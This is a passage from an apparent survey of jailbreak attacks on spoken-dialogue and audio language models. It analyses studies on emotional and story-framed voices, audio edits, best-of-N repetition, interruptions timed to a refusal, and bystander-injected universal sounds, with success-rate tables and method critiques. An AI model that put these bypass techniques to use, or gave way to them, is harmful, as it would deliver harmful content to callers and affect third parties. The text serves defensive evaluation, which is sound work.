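*StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) varied the wording of harmful requests, the emotion in the voice, and the speaker's apparent age and gender. GPT-4 rewrote each request in an emotional style while keeping its meaning. A synthesiser produced the different emotions, ages and genders by imitating recordings of different people. Seven emotions (including neutral), five age groups and two genders gave 70 possible combinations.

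Trying all 70 combinations on every request would be slow, so Li and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose among them. From a numerical representation of the request, it calculates a probability for each emotion, age group and gender. Combinations that drew more harmful answers earned a higher reward during training, so the network learned to favour them. They trained it on 200 requests from AdvBench and tested it on 50 others, with three attempts at each, not counting the queries used in training.

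Each row of the table adds one element to the attack. The success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model directly answered, as judged by a classifier.

| Version of the attack | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain speech | 10.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| With emotional wording | 15.3% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| With a varied voice as well | 17.2% | 9.6% | 35.1% | 14.8% |
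| With the learned choice of style | 30.5% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 16.9% |

The main source of the gain differed between models. On Ultravox, the varied voice added 9.4 percentage points, most of the total gain. On MERaLiON, a model built for Southeast Asian languages and accents, wording and voice contributed about equally. On the two Qwen models, more than half of the gain came from the network's learned choice of emotion, while the varied voice added less than three points. The network picks one emotion for both the wording and the voice, so we cannot attribute its share of the gain to either one.

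The size of the effect also depends on the judge. The same study used a second measure, based on the safety classifier Llama Guard, that counted answers that broke a safety policy. By this measure, the full attack succeeded on 7.6% of requests for Qwen2.5-Omni instead of 22.2%, and on 10.3% for Ultravox instead of 16.9%. Ultravox often said it would be glad to help but then gave no harmful content.

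Li and colleagues also changed one attribute at a time. Using an emotional voice while keeping the original words raised the success rate by 9.1 points on average. The success rate was 13.3 points higher for elderly voices than for children's voices, and 8.3 points higher for male voices than for female ones. The researchers suggest that models are more vulnerable to low-pitched speech, although old and young speakers differ in much more than pitch. The gap between male and female voices adds to the doubt about the commanding recordings in Qian and Li's test, because only those recordings used a man's voice.

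The network trained on Qwen2-Audio raised the success rate of several existing attacks on GPT-4o by 2.1 to 9.5 percentage points without further training. However, learning which style suits which request is not necessarily better than using a fixed set of strong deliveries. With matched budgets, Qian and Li's six deliveries succeeded on 44 of 95 requests, while StyleBreak succeeded on 27.

### Stories told in authoritative and caring voices

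A persona or a story can hide a harmful request inside fiction. In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) started from an existing text attack that places the request inside nested stories, in which characters with authority ask for the forbidden material. They had a synthesiser read these stories in five styles based on persuasion research: firm and authoritative, warm and cooperative, urgent, calmly emotional, and playful.

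The study's abstract links the narrative format to a success rate of 98.26% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. That figure actually comes from a different attack, in which a language model rewrote the request over 30 rounds in response to the target's answers. The results for Gemini on the 520 AdvBench requests put it in context:

| Attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash | Requests counted as successes |
|---|---:|
| Story, typed | 86.15% |
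| Story, spoken in the best of five styles | 88.65% |
| 30-round search, ordinary synthetic voice | 89.61% |
| 30-round search, best style kept after each round | 98.26% |

The 98.26% should be compared with 89.61%, so choosing the delivery added 8.65 points, or about 45 requests. Yu and colleagues state that both searches had the same budget. But finding the best style in each round implies testing several, and they do not explain how they counted those tests. Part of this gain could therefore come from extra attempts.

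The scoring favored the attacker. GPT-4o received the attacker's goal and the model's answer and decided whether any part of the answer broke a usage policy. It was instructed to ignore fictional framing and to count any description of illegal activity as a violation, so a story in which a character commits a crime could qualify even if it contained nothing a criminal could use. The 98.26% is better understood as the share of requests that led to some prohibited content than as the share that produced working instructions. The study describes the policy as OpenAI's, but the printed instructions refer to Google's, and it reports no check of GPT-4o's judgments against human labels.

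In the story attack, voice mattered most on GPT-4o's real-time model. Typed stories succeeded on 44.4% of AdvBench requests, a neutral voice on about 48%, and the best of the five voice styles on 57.9%. A warm voice had a larger effect on JailbreakBench, another collection, where it succeeded on 66.7% of requests against 47.3% for a neutral voice. On a third collection, the warm voice did slightly worse than the neutral one, at 46% against 49%, and picking the best style after seeing the results hides failures like this.

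The results for Qwen2.5-Omni are hard to interpret because the study gives two figures for the neutral voice on AdvBench, 56.15% in one comparison and 80.3% in another. The best style scored 84.6% in both, so the effect of delivery was either about 28 points or about 4.

When Yu and colleagues removed the story, few attacks succeeded and the voice made little difference. For plain requests from JailbreakBench, an urgent voice raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini. In another test on GPT-4o, neutral and authoritative voices both had a 6.0% success rate. The researchers conclude that changing the voice alone cannot overcome these models' refusals of openly harmful requests.

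The three sets of results suggest that delivery has the most effect when the words have already brought a model close to answering. A plain request was too far from succeeding for tone to matter, and a story that already worked on 86% of requests left little room for improvement. Typed stories worked a little under half the time on GPT-4o, so it had the most requests where a change of voice could turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse.

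In a small test with human speakers, an authoritative voice again succeeded more often than plain speech. Out of 20 requests told as stories, the authoritative voice succeeded on 11 with GPT-4o and 14 with Gemini, compared with 9 and 12 for plain speech. A difference of two requests is too small to establish an effect.

### Edits to a single recording

An audio edit, unlike a performed emotion, can change a single feature of a recording. For *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) turned 4,700 harmful questions into speech and made 20 edited versions of each. They changed the speed, overall pitch, intonation, and the loudness of one part of the recording, which they call emphasis. Other edits imitated the accents and voices of celebrities, added noise, or inserted laughs and screams.

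Each recording was tried once. An answer counted as harmful if Llama Guard flagged it and it was longer than 50 words. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for the 2,497 most explicit questions. GPT-4o answered a sample of 262 because of cost.

| Edit | Qwen2-Audio (16.8% unedited) | MiniCPM-o 2.6 (18.2%) | SALMONN 13B (31.3%) | GPT-4o (0.7%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
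| Emphasis | −4.3 to −1.6 | −1.1 to +1.0 | +16.1 to +20.5 | +0.4 |
| Slower | −4.4 | +1.6 | +16.8 | +0.4 |
| Faster | +1.1 | −2.2 | −22.9 | +1.5 |
| Rise and fall of pitch | −5.1 to −3.3 | +0.3 to +3.8 | −1.0 to +11.7 | +0.4 to +1.5 |
| Overall pitch | −5.1 to −2.6 | −0.3 to +7.9 | +6.0 to +24.1 | 0 to +1.2 |
| Celebrity accent | −5.3 to −4.0 | +0.8 to +7.9 | +12.4 to +20.1 | 0 to +1.5 |

Of the 20 edits, 19 made the attack less successful on Qwen2-Audio, but most made it considerably more successful on SALMONN 13B. Effects varied even within one model family. The strongest change to intonation raised the success rate by 11.7 percentage points on SALMONN 13B and lowered it by 25.0 on the smaller SALMONN 7B. For GPT-4o, a change of 1.5 points corresponds to four requests.

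The matched-text tests left open whether pace alone explains the effect of fast speech. Qian and Li's fast recordings, at about 1.6 times the neutral pace, raised the attack success rate on Qwen2-Audio by almost 30 points. Cheng and colleagues sped up existing recordings by a similar factor while preserving pitch, and the rate on the same model rose by only 1.1 points. The requests and judges differed, but a gap this large suggests that pace alone did not cause Qian and Li's result. A synthesiser asked to speak quickly may also change stress, articulation or voice quality.

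### How success grows with the number of attempts

Cheng and colleagues then combined the edits, made 32 versions of each of 262 requests, and counted a request as a success if any version worked. The success rate rose from 13.3% to 48.8% on Qwen2-Audio, from 31.6% to 85.1% on SALMONN 7B and from 0.7% to 8.4% on GPT-4o. Qwen2-Audio had resisted almost every edit in the single-attempt test, so these gains come largely from repeated attempts.

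If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, a 13.3% chance of success per attempt on Qwen2-Audio would give a 99% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. Even if the edits had lowered the chance per attempt to 10%, the result would be 97%. The observed 48.8% is much lower because real attempts are not independent.

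The main reason is that some requests are much harder than others. The example below compares two invented sets of requests. In both, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average, and repeated attempts at the same request are independent.

| Attempts per request | Every request has a 10% chance | Half have a 20% chance, half have none |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
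| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% |

In the second set, the easy requests soon succeed, and further attempts go to the impossible ones. For a given average success rate, differences in difficulty can only lower the result below the formula's prediction. Attempts can also be linked because the model's answers do not vary. A model that always chooses its most probable next token should give the same answer all 20 times if it is played the same recording 20 times.

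In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) allowed many more attempts. They recorded people reading 159 harmful requests and applied random combinations of changes to speed, pitch, volume and background sound. They stopped when the model gave a harmful answer or after 7,200 attempts, and people checked the answers that an automatic judge had flagged. The attack succeeded on 59% of requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% for GPT-4o's real-time model and 87% for DiVA, an open research model. Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones, but the experiment is still useful for showing how success depends on the number of attempts.

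As a control, Hughes and colleagues sent the unaltered recordings up to 500 times, with the model's normal random variation switched on. With the same number of attempts, random changes to the sound succeeded on three times as many requests as repetition alone for GPT-4o, and 4.75 times as many for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But no particular change worked reliably. When the researchers sent successful recordings again, the models gave a harmful answer only about 15% of the time. The researchers attribute the attack's success to varied inputs combined with the model's randomness. They found no clear link between the type of change and the content of the request.

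The success rate (ASR) followed a power law in the number of attempts, N:

−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b differ between models. If an attack succeeds on 40% of requests after 100 attempts and b is 0.3 (an illustrative value), the power law gives 63% after 1,000 attempts and 79% after 10,000. If all requests were equally hard and attempts were independent, the rate would be 99.4% after 1,000. The slow growth means that a few hundred attempts find most of the easy failures, while the remaining requests take more and more attempts to break. The power law also lets a tester estimate the results of a large attack from a smaller one. For audio, predictions from the first 1,000 attempts missed the final rate by 2.5 percentage points on average.

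Some requests appear to need more attempts than others across many models. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts needed on each model, and the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same order. They used text inputs, so this is indirect evidence for speech.

A spoken introduction can spare an attacker many of these attempts. Hughes and colleagues used a language model to write an introduction that weakened refusals, converted it to speech, and placed it before each request. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, this raised the final success rate from 59% to 87%. Across the two Gemini models, the attack with the introduction needed about 222 times fewer attempts on average to match the final success rate of the search without it.

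### Comparing success with cost

A high success rate after thousands of attempts is weak evidence that an attack would work for a caller who may have time for only a few. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares families of attack by both success and time. Feng also led the earlier study of six emotions at three strengths.

Attacks can be sorted by the stage at which they intervene. Semantic attacks change what the speaker says. Acoustic attacks change the delivery and voice, including accent, emotion, age and gender. Signal attacks process the recording itself, for example by adding noise or altering its pitch. Embedding attacks change the model's internal representation of the sound, which requires access that a caller does not have.

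In May 2026, Feng and colleagues tested five attacks from the first three groups on ten open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. Three were semantic attacks with one attempt each. A literal attack openly told the model to ignore its rules, a narrative attack gave it a role to play, and a dilution attack surrounded the request with harmless tasks. The other two, an acoustic attack and a signal attack, each used up to 20 attempts. The last column of the table shows the average time per request divided by the success rate.

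| Attack | Attempts per request | Requests that succeeded | Seconds per request | Seconds per success (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain spoken request | 1 | 7.1% | 3.3 | 47 |
| Literal | 1 | 17.6% | 10.7 | 61 |
| Narrative | 1 | 37.6% | 11.9 | 32 |
| Dilution | 1 | 16.5% | 11.2 | 68 |
| Acoustic search | 20 | 45.8% | 74.8 | 163 |
| Signal search | 20 | 22.3% | 58.5 | 262 |

The acoustic search succeeded on the most requests, but the narrative attack's success rate was only about eight percentage points lower, and it used a single attempt and took about a sixth of the time. The times depend on the researchers' hardware and include preparing the speech, which an attacker could do in advance. Excluding preparation, the narrative attack took 6.8 seconds per request and the acoustic search took 31.4. During a live call, an attacker using the search would also have to make the same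 harmful request up to 20 times without the operator ending the call.

Besides changing the voice, the acoustic search translated requests into nine other languages, and only 283 of its 2,000 recordings were in English. A model that refuses a request in English may answer it in Korean, regardless of the voice, because its safety training covered less Korean. Feng and colleagues list which languages and voices appeared among the successful recordings but caution that the list does not show what caused the success.

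The signal search gives a clearer estimate of the effect of sound because it kept the same English words throughout. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating the original recording should have made no difference. The rise from 7.1% to 22.3% therefore came from changing the sound, with up to 20 attempts. Those changes included noise, echo and telephone-style compression as well as speed and pitch, so only part of the gain comes from prosody.

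The averages also combine models with opposite weaknesses. Qwen3-Omni answered none of the plain requests and only 1% after the signal search, but the narrative attack succeeded on 45%. On Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3, the narrative attack succeeded on only 5% of requests and the signal search on 62%. A developer who tested only one of these attacks would have judged one of the models to be safe.

The judge in this comparison was stricter than the one behind the 98.26% figure. It counted an answer only if it addressed the harmful part of the request with specific, usable or directly requested content, which excluded fictional discussion without such content. Its agreement with human labels on a sample of answers was 0.86 out of 1. Feng and colleagues did not test commercial models or live voice agents.

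### What a cascaded agent blocks

A commanding tone, an elderly voice or a shift in pitch does not affect a cascaded agent's language model if the transcript stays the same. When the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed 160 recordings altered for the signal search, it got an average of 1.9% of the words wrong, so a cascaded agent using Whisper would give its language model nearly the same text on every attempt. The attacker could still benefit from random variation in the model's answers, and occasionally from a transcription error, but would lose most of the variety that made the search effective.

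Attacks that rely on wording remain possible after transcription, because a recogniser transcribes a story or an emotional plea as faithfully as any other speech. In Li and colleagues' experiment, emotional rewriting raised the success rate of typed requests from 1.1% to 8.9% on Qwen2-Audio and from 1.0% to 9.6% on Ultravox. On Ultravox, the rewritten requests succeeded less often in plain speech (5.4%) than in text. Translated requests can also survive transcription if the recogniser supports the language.

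For some models, transcribing speech could help the attacker. Yu and colleagues' stories succeeded on 98.85% of requests when typed to Qwen2.5-Omni, but on 84.64% when spoken in the most effective style. Safety training does not explain most of the difference, because only 13.1% of the failed spoken attempts were refusals. In the rest, the model stopped early or repeated itself, and a cascaded agent that transcribed the stories accurately would remove that obstacle.

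## Interrupting the agent while it is answering

The attacks described so far reach the model before it begins to answer. A caller can also wait until the model starts to refuse and then talk over it. In a turn-based agent, a successful barge-in ends the answer, and the caller's words begin a new turn. A full-duplex model keeps processing audio while it speaks, so the caller's words can change the rest of the same answer.

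### How new speech changes an unfinished answer

A full-duplex model builds its answer in very short steps. PersonaPlex, which NVIDIA based on an earlier model called Moshi, takes a step every 80 milliseconds. In each step it receives the latest slice of the user's sound and produces a slice of its own speech, along with text that guides what it says. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, describe the general rule for models of this kind. Each new piece of output depends on the user's audio and on the model's own earlier output:

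P(next output | user's audio so far, model's output so far)

P is the probability the model gives to each possible next piece. One second into a refusal, PersonaPlex has taken about 12 steps and produced the refusal's opening words. If the user speaks now, every later step depends on the user's new words as well as on the refusal so far. The rule does not make the model decide at the start whether to answer and then keep to that decision.

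Text models are vulnerable to a related attack called prefilling. An attacker who can edit the model's answer writes its first few words, as if the model had already agreed to help, and the model continues from there. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) argues that this works because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that is already past them is much more likely to comply.

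Roh and colleagues used this research to write the interruptions for DuplexJail, but they played the words as user speech. In the rule above, an interruption changes only the user's audio, while prefilling changes the model's output so far. The spoken version should be weaker, because the words come from the user instead of the model and any refusal the model has already spoken remains in its output. Prefilling is a plausible explanation for the results that follow, but Roh and colleagues did not test it. A direct test would compare the effect of speaking the words with that of inserting them into the model's own text.

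### Four models, 720 requests and fixed interruptions

DuplexJail, published in September 2026, tests four open models: PersonaPlex, PersonaPlex-RL, FLM-Audio and BayLing-Duplex. PersonaPlex-RL is a version of PersonaPlex that Kyutai, a Paris laboratory, trained further to make its conversation smoother. The harmful requests came from AdvBench (520) and HarmBench (200). A speech synthesiser read the requests and interruptions in one neutral voice, so a change of tone cannot explain the results.

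Roh and colleagues first screened short interruptions on PersonaPlex with the AdvBench requests and report results for eight. Without an interruption, 6.2% of trials produced a harmful response. Three phrases that led into an answer and left the model to complete it raised the rate to 37.9%, 23.8% and 23.3%, and a fourth phrase raised it to 12.1%. The other four lowered it, with a simple plea for help reducing it to zero, so interruption alone did not make PersonaPlex more likely to comply. Because the researchers timed every phrase by the same rule, the differences come mainly from the wording.

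The researchers kept the three most successful phrases for the main experiment and used them unchanged with every request and model. An attacker could therefore record one phrase in advance and play it whatever the request was. They compared fixed delays and refusal-triggered timing with two controls:

- The fixed delays were 0.5 and 1.0 seconds after the end of the request. Roh and colleagues chose them after inspecting 100 responses.
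- With refusal-triggered timing, the phrase began one 80-millisecond step after stock words of refusal appeared in the model's text.
- As one control, the phrase began as soon as the request ended.
- As another control, the phrase came after the model had finished its first answer, which the software recognised by 0.9 seconds of silence. This is an ordinary follow-up and doesn't interrupt anything.

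Whisper transcribed each response, and a classifier trained for HarmBench evaluated the transcript together with the original request. Attack success rates are per trial, averaged over three runs. The table gives results for the phrase that did best in the screening.

| Model and requests | No interruption | End of request | 0.5 s after request | 1.0 s after request | On a refusal | After the answer |
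|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PersonaPlex, AdvBench | 6.5% | 29.3% | 38.2% | 40.3% | 35.6% | 31.2% |
| PersonaPlex-RL, AdvBench | 9.4% | 39.9% | 46.2% | 48.7% | 48.6% | 37.9% |
| FLM-Audio, AdvBench | 19.3% | 15.1% | 13.3% | 18.6% | 18.7% | 20.2% |
| BayLing-Duplex, AdvBench | 41.2% | 34.2% | 21.6% | 15.3% | Not tested | 40.3% |
| PersonaPlex, HarmBench | 11.0% | 19.5% | 25.7% | 20.5% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
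| PersonaPlex-RL, HarmBench | 14.7% | 30.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 30.2% | 28.3% |
| FLM-Audio, HarmBench | 6.5% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| BayLing-Duplex, HarmBench | 31.3% | 20.0% | 13.7% | 8.8% | Not tested | 25.7% |

BayLing-Duplex does not provide its text as it speaks, so the researchers could not test refusal-triggered timing on it. The baselines also do not rank the models fairly, because both PersonaPlex models had a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. FLM-Audio's released interface does not accept such an instruction, and BayLing-Duplex did not produce usable output with one.

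### Large rises in one family of models

A one-second delay raised the AdvBench success rate by 33.8 percentage points on PersonaPlex and 39.3 on PersonaPlex-RL. A half-second delay raised the HarmBench success rate by 14.7 and 12.3 points, respectively. The HarmBench figures better indicate how well the attack would work on new requests, because Roh and colleagues chose the phrase for its success on PersonaPlex with AdvBench.

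HarmBench requests also drew fewer stock refusals. The refusal-triggered interruption played in about 84% of AdvBench trials on the two PersonaPlex models, but in only about 59% of HarmBench trials. Dividing each rise by the share of trials with an interruption gives a rough effect per interruption, which for PersonaPlex is 35 points on AdvBench (29.1 / 0.84) and 19 points on HarmBench (11.2 / 0.59). So having fewer interruptions on HarmBench explains only part of the difference between the two benchmarks.

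This phrase had little effect on FLM-Audio, but another of the three, with a half-second delay, raised the success rate from 19.3% to 29.6% on AdvBench and from 6.5% to 20.2% on HarmBench. With a one-second delay, the effect disappeared, and the rates were 17.3% and 5.5%.

The likely reason is that FLM-Audio starts speaking later. Roh and colleagues used recordings without interruptions to estimate when each model normally talks. Half a second after the request, both PersonaPlex models had begun answering in every trial, while FLM-Audio had begun in only 5.4% of trials, rising to 78.8% after one second. Its largest increase therefore came mostly from words that arrived between the request and the answer, not from an interruption.

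The experiment included no commercial systems, so it did not measure GPT-Live-1, a full-duplex model that *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) used as a simulated caller.

### How much of the effect comes from timing

For both models, about 73% of the increase on AdvBench did not require an interruption. When the same phrase came after the model had finished its answer, it added 24.7 of the 33.8 points on PersonaPlex and 28.5 of the 39.3 points on PersonaPlex-RL. Interrupting after one second added only 9.1 and 10.8 points more.

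On HarmBench, even this advantage was unreliable. On PersonaPlex, interrupting with a half-second delay beat the follow-up by 2.0 points, but its result had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across the three runs. Interrupting with a one-second delay did worse than the follow-up. On PersonaPlex-RL, both fixed delays did worse than both controls, and the refusal-triggered interruption only matched the phrase played at the end of the request.

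Any voice agent that holds a conversation can receive a follow-up, even if it never listens while it speaks. Much of what DuplexJail measured is therefore a weakness in how these models handle a follow-up after a refusal, and turning off interruptions would not remove it.

The phrase mattered more than the timing. On PersonaPlex with AdvBench, the best phrase had success rates of 35.6% to 40.3% across the two fixed delays and on a refusal, while one of the other phrases stayed between 23.0% and 23.1%. Changing the phrase could add up to 17 points, compared with less than five for changing the timing of the best phrase.

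The timing controls are not perfect. In a separate test by Ohashi and colleagues, PersonaPlex started speaking within 0.22 seconds on average after a user stopped, and PersonaPlex-RL within 0.09 seconds. A control phrase that begins at the end of the request will therefore usually overlap the answer too. In the follow-up control, the software does not always detect the end of an answer. On FLM-Audio, it delivered the follow-up in only 48.1% of AdvBench trials and 40.0% of HarmBench trials. Roh and colleagues do not give the same figures for PersonaPlex. If some of its trials also received no follow-up, the real advantage of interrupting would be smaller than nine points.

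The researchers also tested the best phrase on AdvBench at a wider range of delays, up to ten seconds. Success on both PersonaPlex models peaked at around one second but stayed above the baseline at every delay, so a caller who reacts slowly would lose some of the effect but not all of it. Interrupting a model mid-answer is not enough for the attack to succeed. Two seconds after the request, all four models would normally have been mid-answer in at least 97.5% of trials, yet the attack's success rates still differed widely between them.

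### A harmful response may not be a reversed refusal

The classifier judged each response as a whole, so a verdict of "harmful" does not show when the harmful content came. The model may have begun to refuse and then complied after hearing the interruption, or it may have been complying from the start. With a fixed delay, both cases count as successful attacks, although the interruption changed the outcome only in the first.

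With refusal-triggered timing, the phrase played only after words of refusal. Trials without those words ran exactly as in the baseline, where 6.5% of PersonaPlex trials produced harmful responses. They should therefore account for at most 6.5 percentage points of the 35.6% harmful rate under this timing. So at least 29% of all trials must have included words of refusal, an interruption and a harmful verdict. The same calculation gives 39% for PersonaPlex-RL.

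This makes it likely that many refusals turned into compliance, but it does not prove the order of events. The trigger words included "I can't", which may appear in a sentence that isn't a refusal. A model can also give harmful details first and apologise afterwards.

The screening results suggest that PersonaPlex sometimes mixes refusal and compliance without any interruption. The plea for help could play only after words of refusal, yet it reduced harmful responses from 6.2% to zero. If the uninterrupted trials matched the baseline exactly, nearly all of the baseline's harmful responses must have contained such words. To count real reversals, a researcher would have to split each transcript at the interruption and judge the two parts separately.

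### A lower score may only mean a shorter answer

Interrupting BayLing-Duplex after one second reduced the attack success rate on AdvBench from 41.2% to 15.3%. The interruption may have made the model more careful, but Roh and colleagues warn that it may also silence the model or cut off its answer, and an unfinished answer has less room for harmful content.

The pattern across timings fits the second explanation better. The success rate was 40.3% when the phrase came after the answer, almost the same as without an interruption, and it was also close to that baseline when the phrase came ten seconds after the request. In both cases the model had time to give its harmful answer before the new speech arrived. Among the fixed delays in the main test, the largest recorded drop in the success rate came at one second, when BayLing-Duplex would normally have started speaking but would have said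 very little. Comparing answer lengths with and without the interruption would help to settle the question.

If the score fell only because the model stopped talking, the model is little safer, because the caller could ask again and let it finish. Developers can also cause this behaviour by accident. In *SteerDuplex*, Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues (2026) trained a full-duplex model with rewards for good timing and found that it could improve its interruption scores by stopping when it should have continued. Such a model could also look safer under attack because it stops so readily.

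### Ordinary interruptions do not weaken refusals

Several benchmarks test full-duplex models with interruptions that are not designed as attacks. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, by Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), measures how systems react to 200 interruptions but does not measure refusals. It shows that some systems are much easier to interrupt than others. OpenAI's real-time version of GPT-4o responded to the content of 78% of the interruptions and stopped talking after an average of 0.23 seconds. Amazon's Nova Sonic responded to 24%, continued its earlier answer in 71% and took 2.25 seconds to stop. An attacker would probably find it harder to redirect Nova Sonic in mid-answer, but so would a customer trying to correct a mistake. The system that stopped talking fastest also reacted most often to speech not meant for it, which exposes it to false interruptions.

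Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) measured refusals directly in *MTR-DuplexBench*. They arranged AdvBench requests into 100 conversations of ten requests each. In one version, the user waited for each answer to end, and in the other, the user interrupted every answer. The table gives the average refusal rate over the ten requests.

| System | User waits | User interrupts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moshi | 91.0% | 90.7% |
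| Freeze-Omni | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| VocalNet | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Cascaded agent | 97.2% | 97.8% |

Only Moshi and Freeze-Omni can listen while they speak. For the other two systems, the researchers assumed that the system would stop talking as soon as it detected the user's voice. No refusal rate changed by more than 0.6 percentage points.

These results are consistent with DuplexJail because the interruptions had a different purpose. In *MTR-DuplexBench*, the user interrupts with the next request and drops the previous one, while in DuplexJail the user pushes for an answer to the request that the model is refusing. Together with the four phrases that lowered PersonaPlex's success rate, the stable refusal rates suggest that the harm comes mostly from what the user says when interrupting. A developer who tests only with harmless or unrelated interruptions could miss the problem.

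*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*, by Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), simulates a determined caller somewhat more closely. An OpenAI speech model plays the user and repeats or rephrases a request until it reaches its goal. It either waits for the tested system to finish or pause, or takes turns faster and may interrupt. A language model then rates safety from 1 to 5, based on how well the tested system recognised danger, set limits and steered the conversation somewhere safer.

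With the faster user, the score fell from 4.27 to 3.94 for Freeze-Omni and from 4.53 to 4.44 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, but rose from 3.51 to 3.67 for Moshi. These changes are small. The ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with those of human judges, so the benchmark is better suited to finding large differences than to detecting a shift of a tenth of a point.

### Safety after training for smoother conversation

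Developers want a full-duplex model to give way quickly when a user interrupts. Ohashi and colleagues used short clips from recordings of two people talking to train Moshi and PersonaPlex to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. The models earned rewards for staying silent during a speaker's pauses, taking their turn promptly, giving backchannels at suitable moments and responding quickly after an interruption. Another language model rewarded relevant, natural replies. None of the rewards was for refusing a harmful request or keeping to a refusal under pressure.

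The researchers trained two versions of each model, one on Fisher, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, and the other on Seamless Interaction, which contains improvised scenes by actors and conversations between members of the public. Both versions of PersonaPlex responded to interruptions more reliably and more quickly than the original. The table shows how the training changed the models' scores on the safety task in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*, where 5 is the best score.

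| Model | Before training | After Fisher | After Seamless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moshi | 2.72 | 2.82 | 3.44 |
| PersonaPlex | 3.26 | 3.00 | 3.28 |

PersonaPlex's score fell only after training on Fisher. Ohashi and colleagues suggest that the friendly, cooperative style of Fisher's telephone calls overrode some of the model's safer behaviour. In their published example, the original PersonaPlex already fails to refuse a harmful request, and the Fisher version responds with short sounds of agreement.

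The explanation is reasonable, but a fall of 0.26 points is weak evidence for it because scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the set-up. With a fast-paced user, Moshi scored 3.67 in the test by Lin and colleagues and 2.72 in the test by Ohashi and colleagues. The training also did not always reduce safety, since Moshi's score rose with both collections.

DuplexJail tests the Seamless version of PersonaPlex-RL, which had kept its safety score. This model still gave harmful responses more often than the original PersonaPlex in every comparison Roh and colleagues made. The main results cover 18 combinations of three phrases, three timings and two sets of requests. In 16 of them, the interruption also raised the attack success rate more for PersonaPlex-RL than for the original. The training may have made the model more responsive to all interruptions, including harmful ones, but Roh and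 colleagues did not investigate the cause. The results also come from only one pair of models, and the 18 combinations are not independent tests because they reuse the same requests.

Training a model on conversation doesn't have to make it less safe. Wu, Mazaré and colleagues report in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* that feedback on ordinary conversations made a full-duplex model safer and more accurate. Tyagi and colleagues included safety examples when they trained SteerDuplex, which is based on Moshi. Before any reinforcement learning, it scored 4.65 on the safety task in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*, compared with 2.68 for Moshi and 2.66 for PersonaPlex. On a spoken version of AdvBench, where a higher score is safer, it scored 99.3, compared with 68.2 for Moshi and 5.3 for PersonaPlex.

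That last figure seems to conflict with DuplexJail's finding that PersonaPlex gave harmful responses to only 6.5% of AdvBench requests when the user did not interrupt. The instruction to refuse harmful requests may explain some of the difference. The scoring may explain more of it, because a vague or broken answer can count as harmless without being a refusal. Neither of SteerDuplex's high scores comes from a test in which the user interrupts a refusal and pushes for the answer, so its resistance to that attack is unknown.

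*DiffuPlex* (2026) describes a faster system built on PersonaPlex-RL. It keeps the Seamless version's weights fixed and trains only small additions. If those weights make the Seamless version vulnerable to interruptions, the new system could be vulnerable too, and a test of its speed and conversational timing would not reveal this.

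## Sound injected between the user's last word and the reply

A bystander who plays a sound between the user's last word and the agent's reply may be able to add to the user's request. If this works, the user hears an odd noise and then a wrong answer, which the agent gives as if she had asked for it.

### How an agent treats an extra sound

The effect depends first on when the sound arrives. Suppose the bank customer asks for her balance and stops talking. Until endpointing closes her turn, the agent will normally treat another voice as the rest of her sentence. With an end-to-end model, even a wordless noise can affect the answer.

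Once the agent has closed the user's turn, the effect of injected sound depends more on the agent's design. The agent may add the sound to the user's turn and restart its answer, treat the sound as a barge-in, or ignore it. A full-duplex model may change the answer it is already giving.

If the agent's voice activity detection classifies the injected sound as speech, the user's turn stays open. If it classifies the sound as background noise, the agent may close the turn while the sound is still playing, and some agents may remove the sound before it reaches the model.

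### A sound prepared for an unknown question

In *AudioJailbreak*, Chen and colleagues imagine a small device near a smart speaker, a meeting-room assistant or a public information kiosk. Their "weak adversary", the bystander who cannot know the question in advance, would use it to detect the end of a question and then play the sound automatically.

The attacker prepares the sound in advance, using a copy of the target model or a similar one. Software adjusts a recording until the model tends to begin its reply with words the attacker has chosen. Preparing the sound with several example questions makes it more likely to work after a question the attacker has never heard. The researchers call such a sound universal. They also prepared their sounds to tolerate short delays and, for some tests, room echoes.

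The attacker can start from an openly spoken instruction or from audio that hides the attack's purpose, such as sped-up speech, an unrelated harmless question, rain or music. The user can still hear these disguised sounds.

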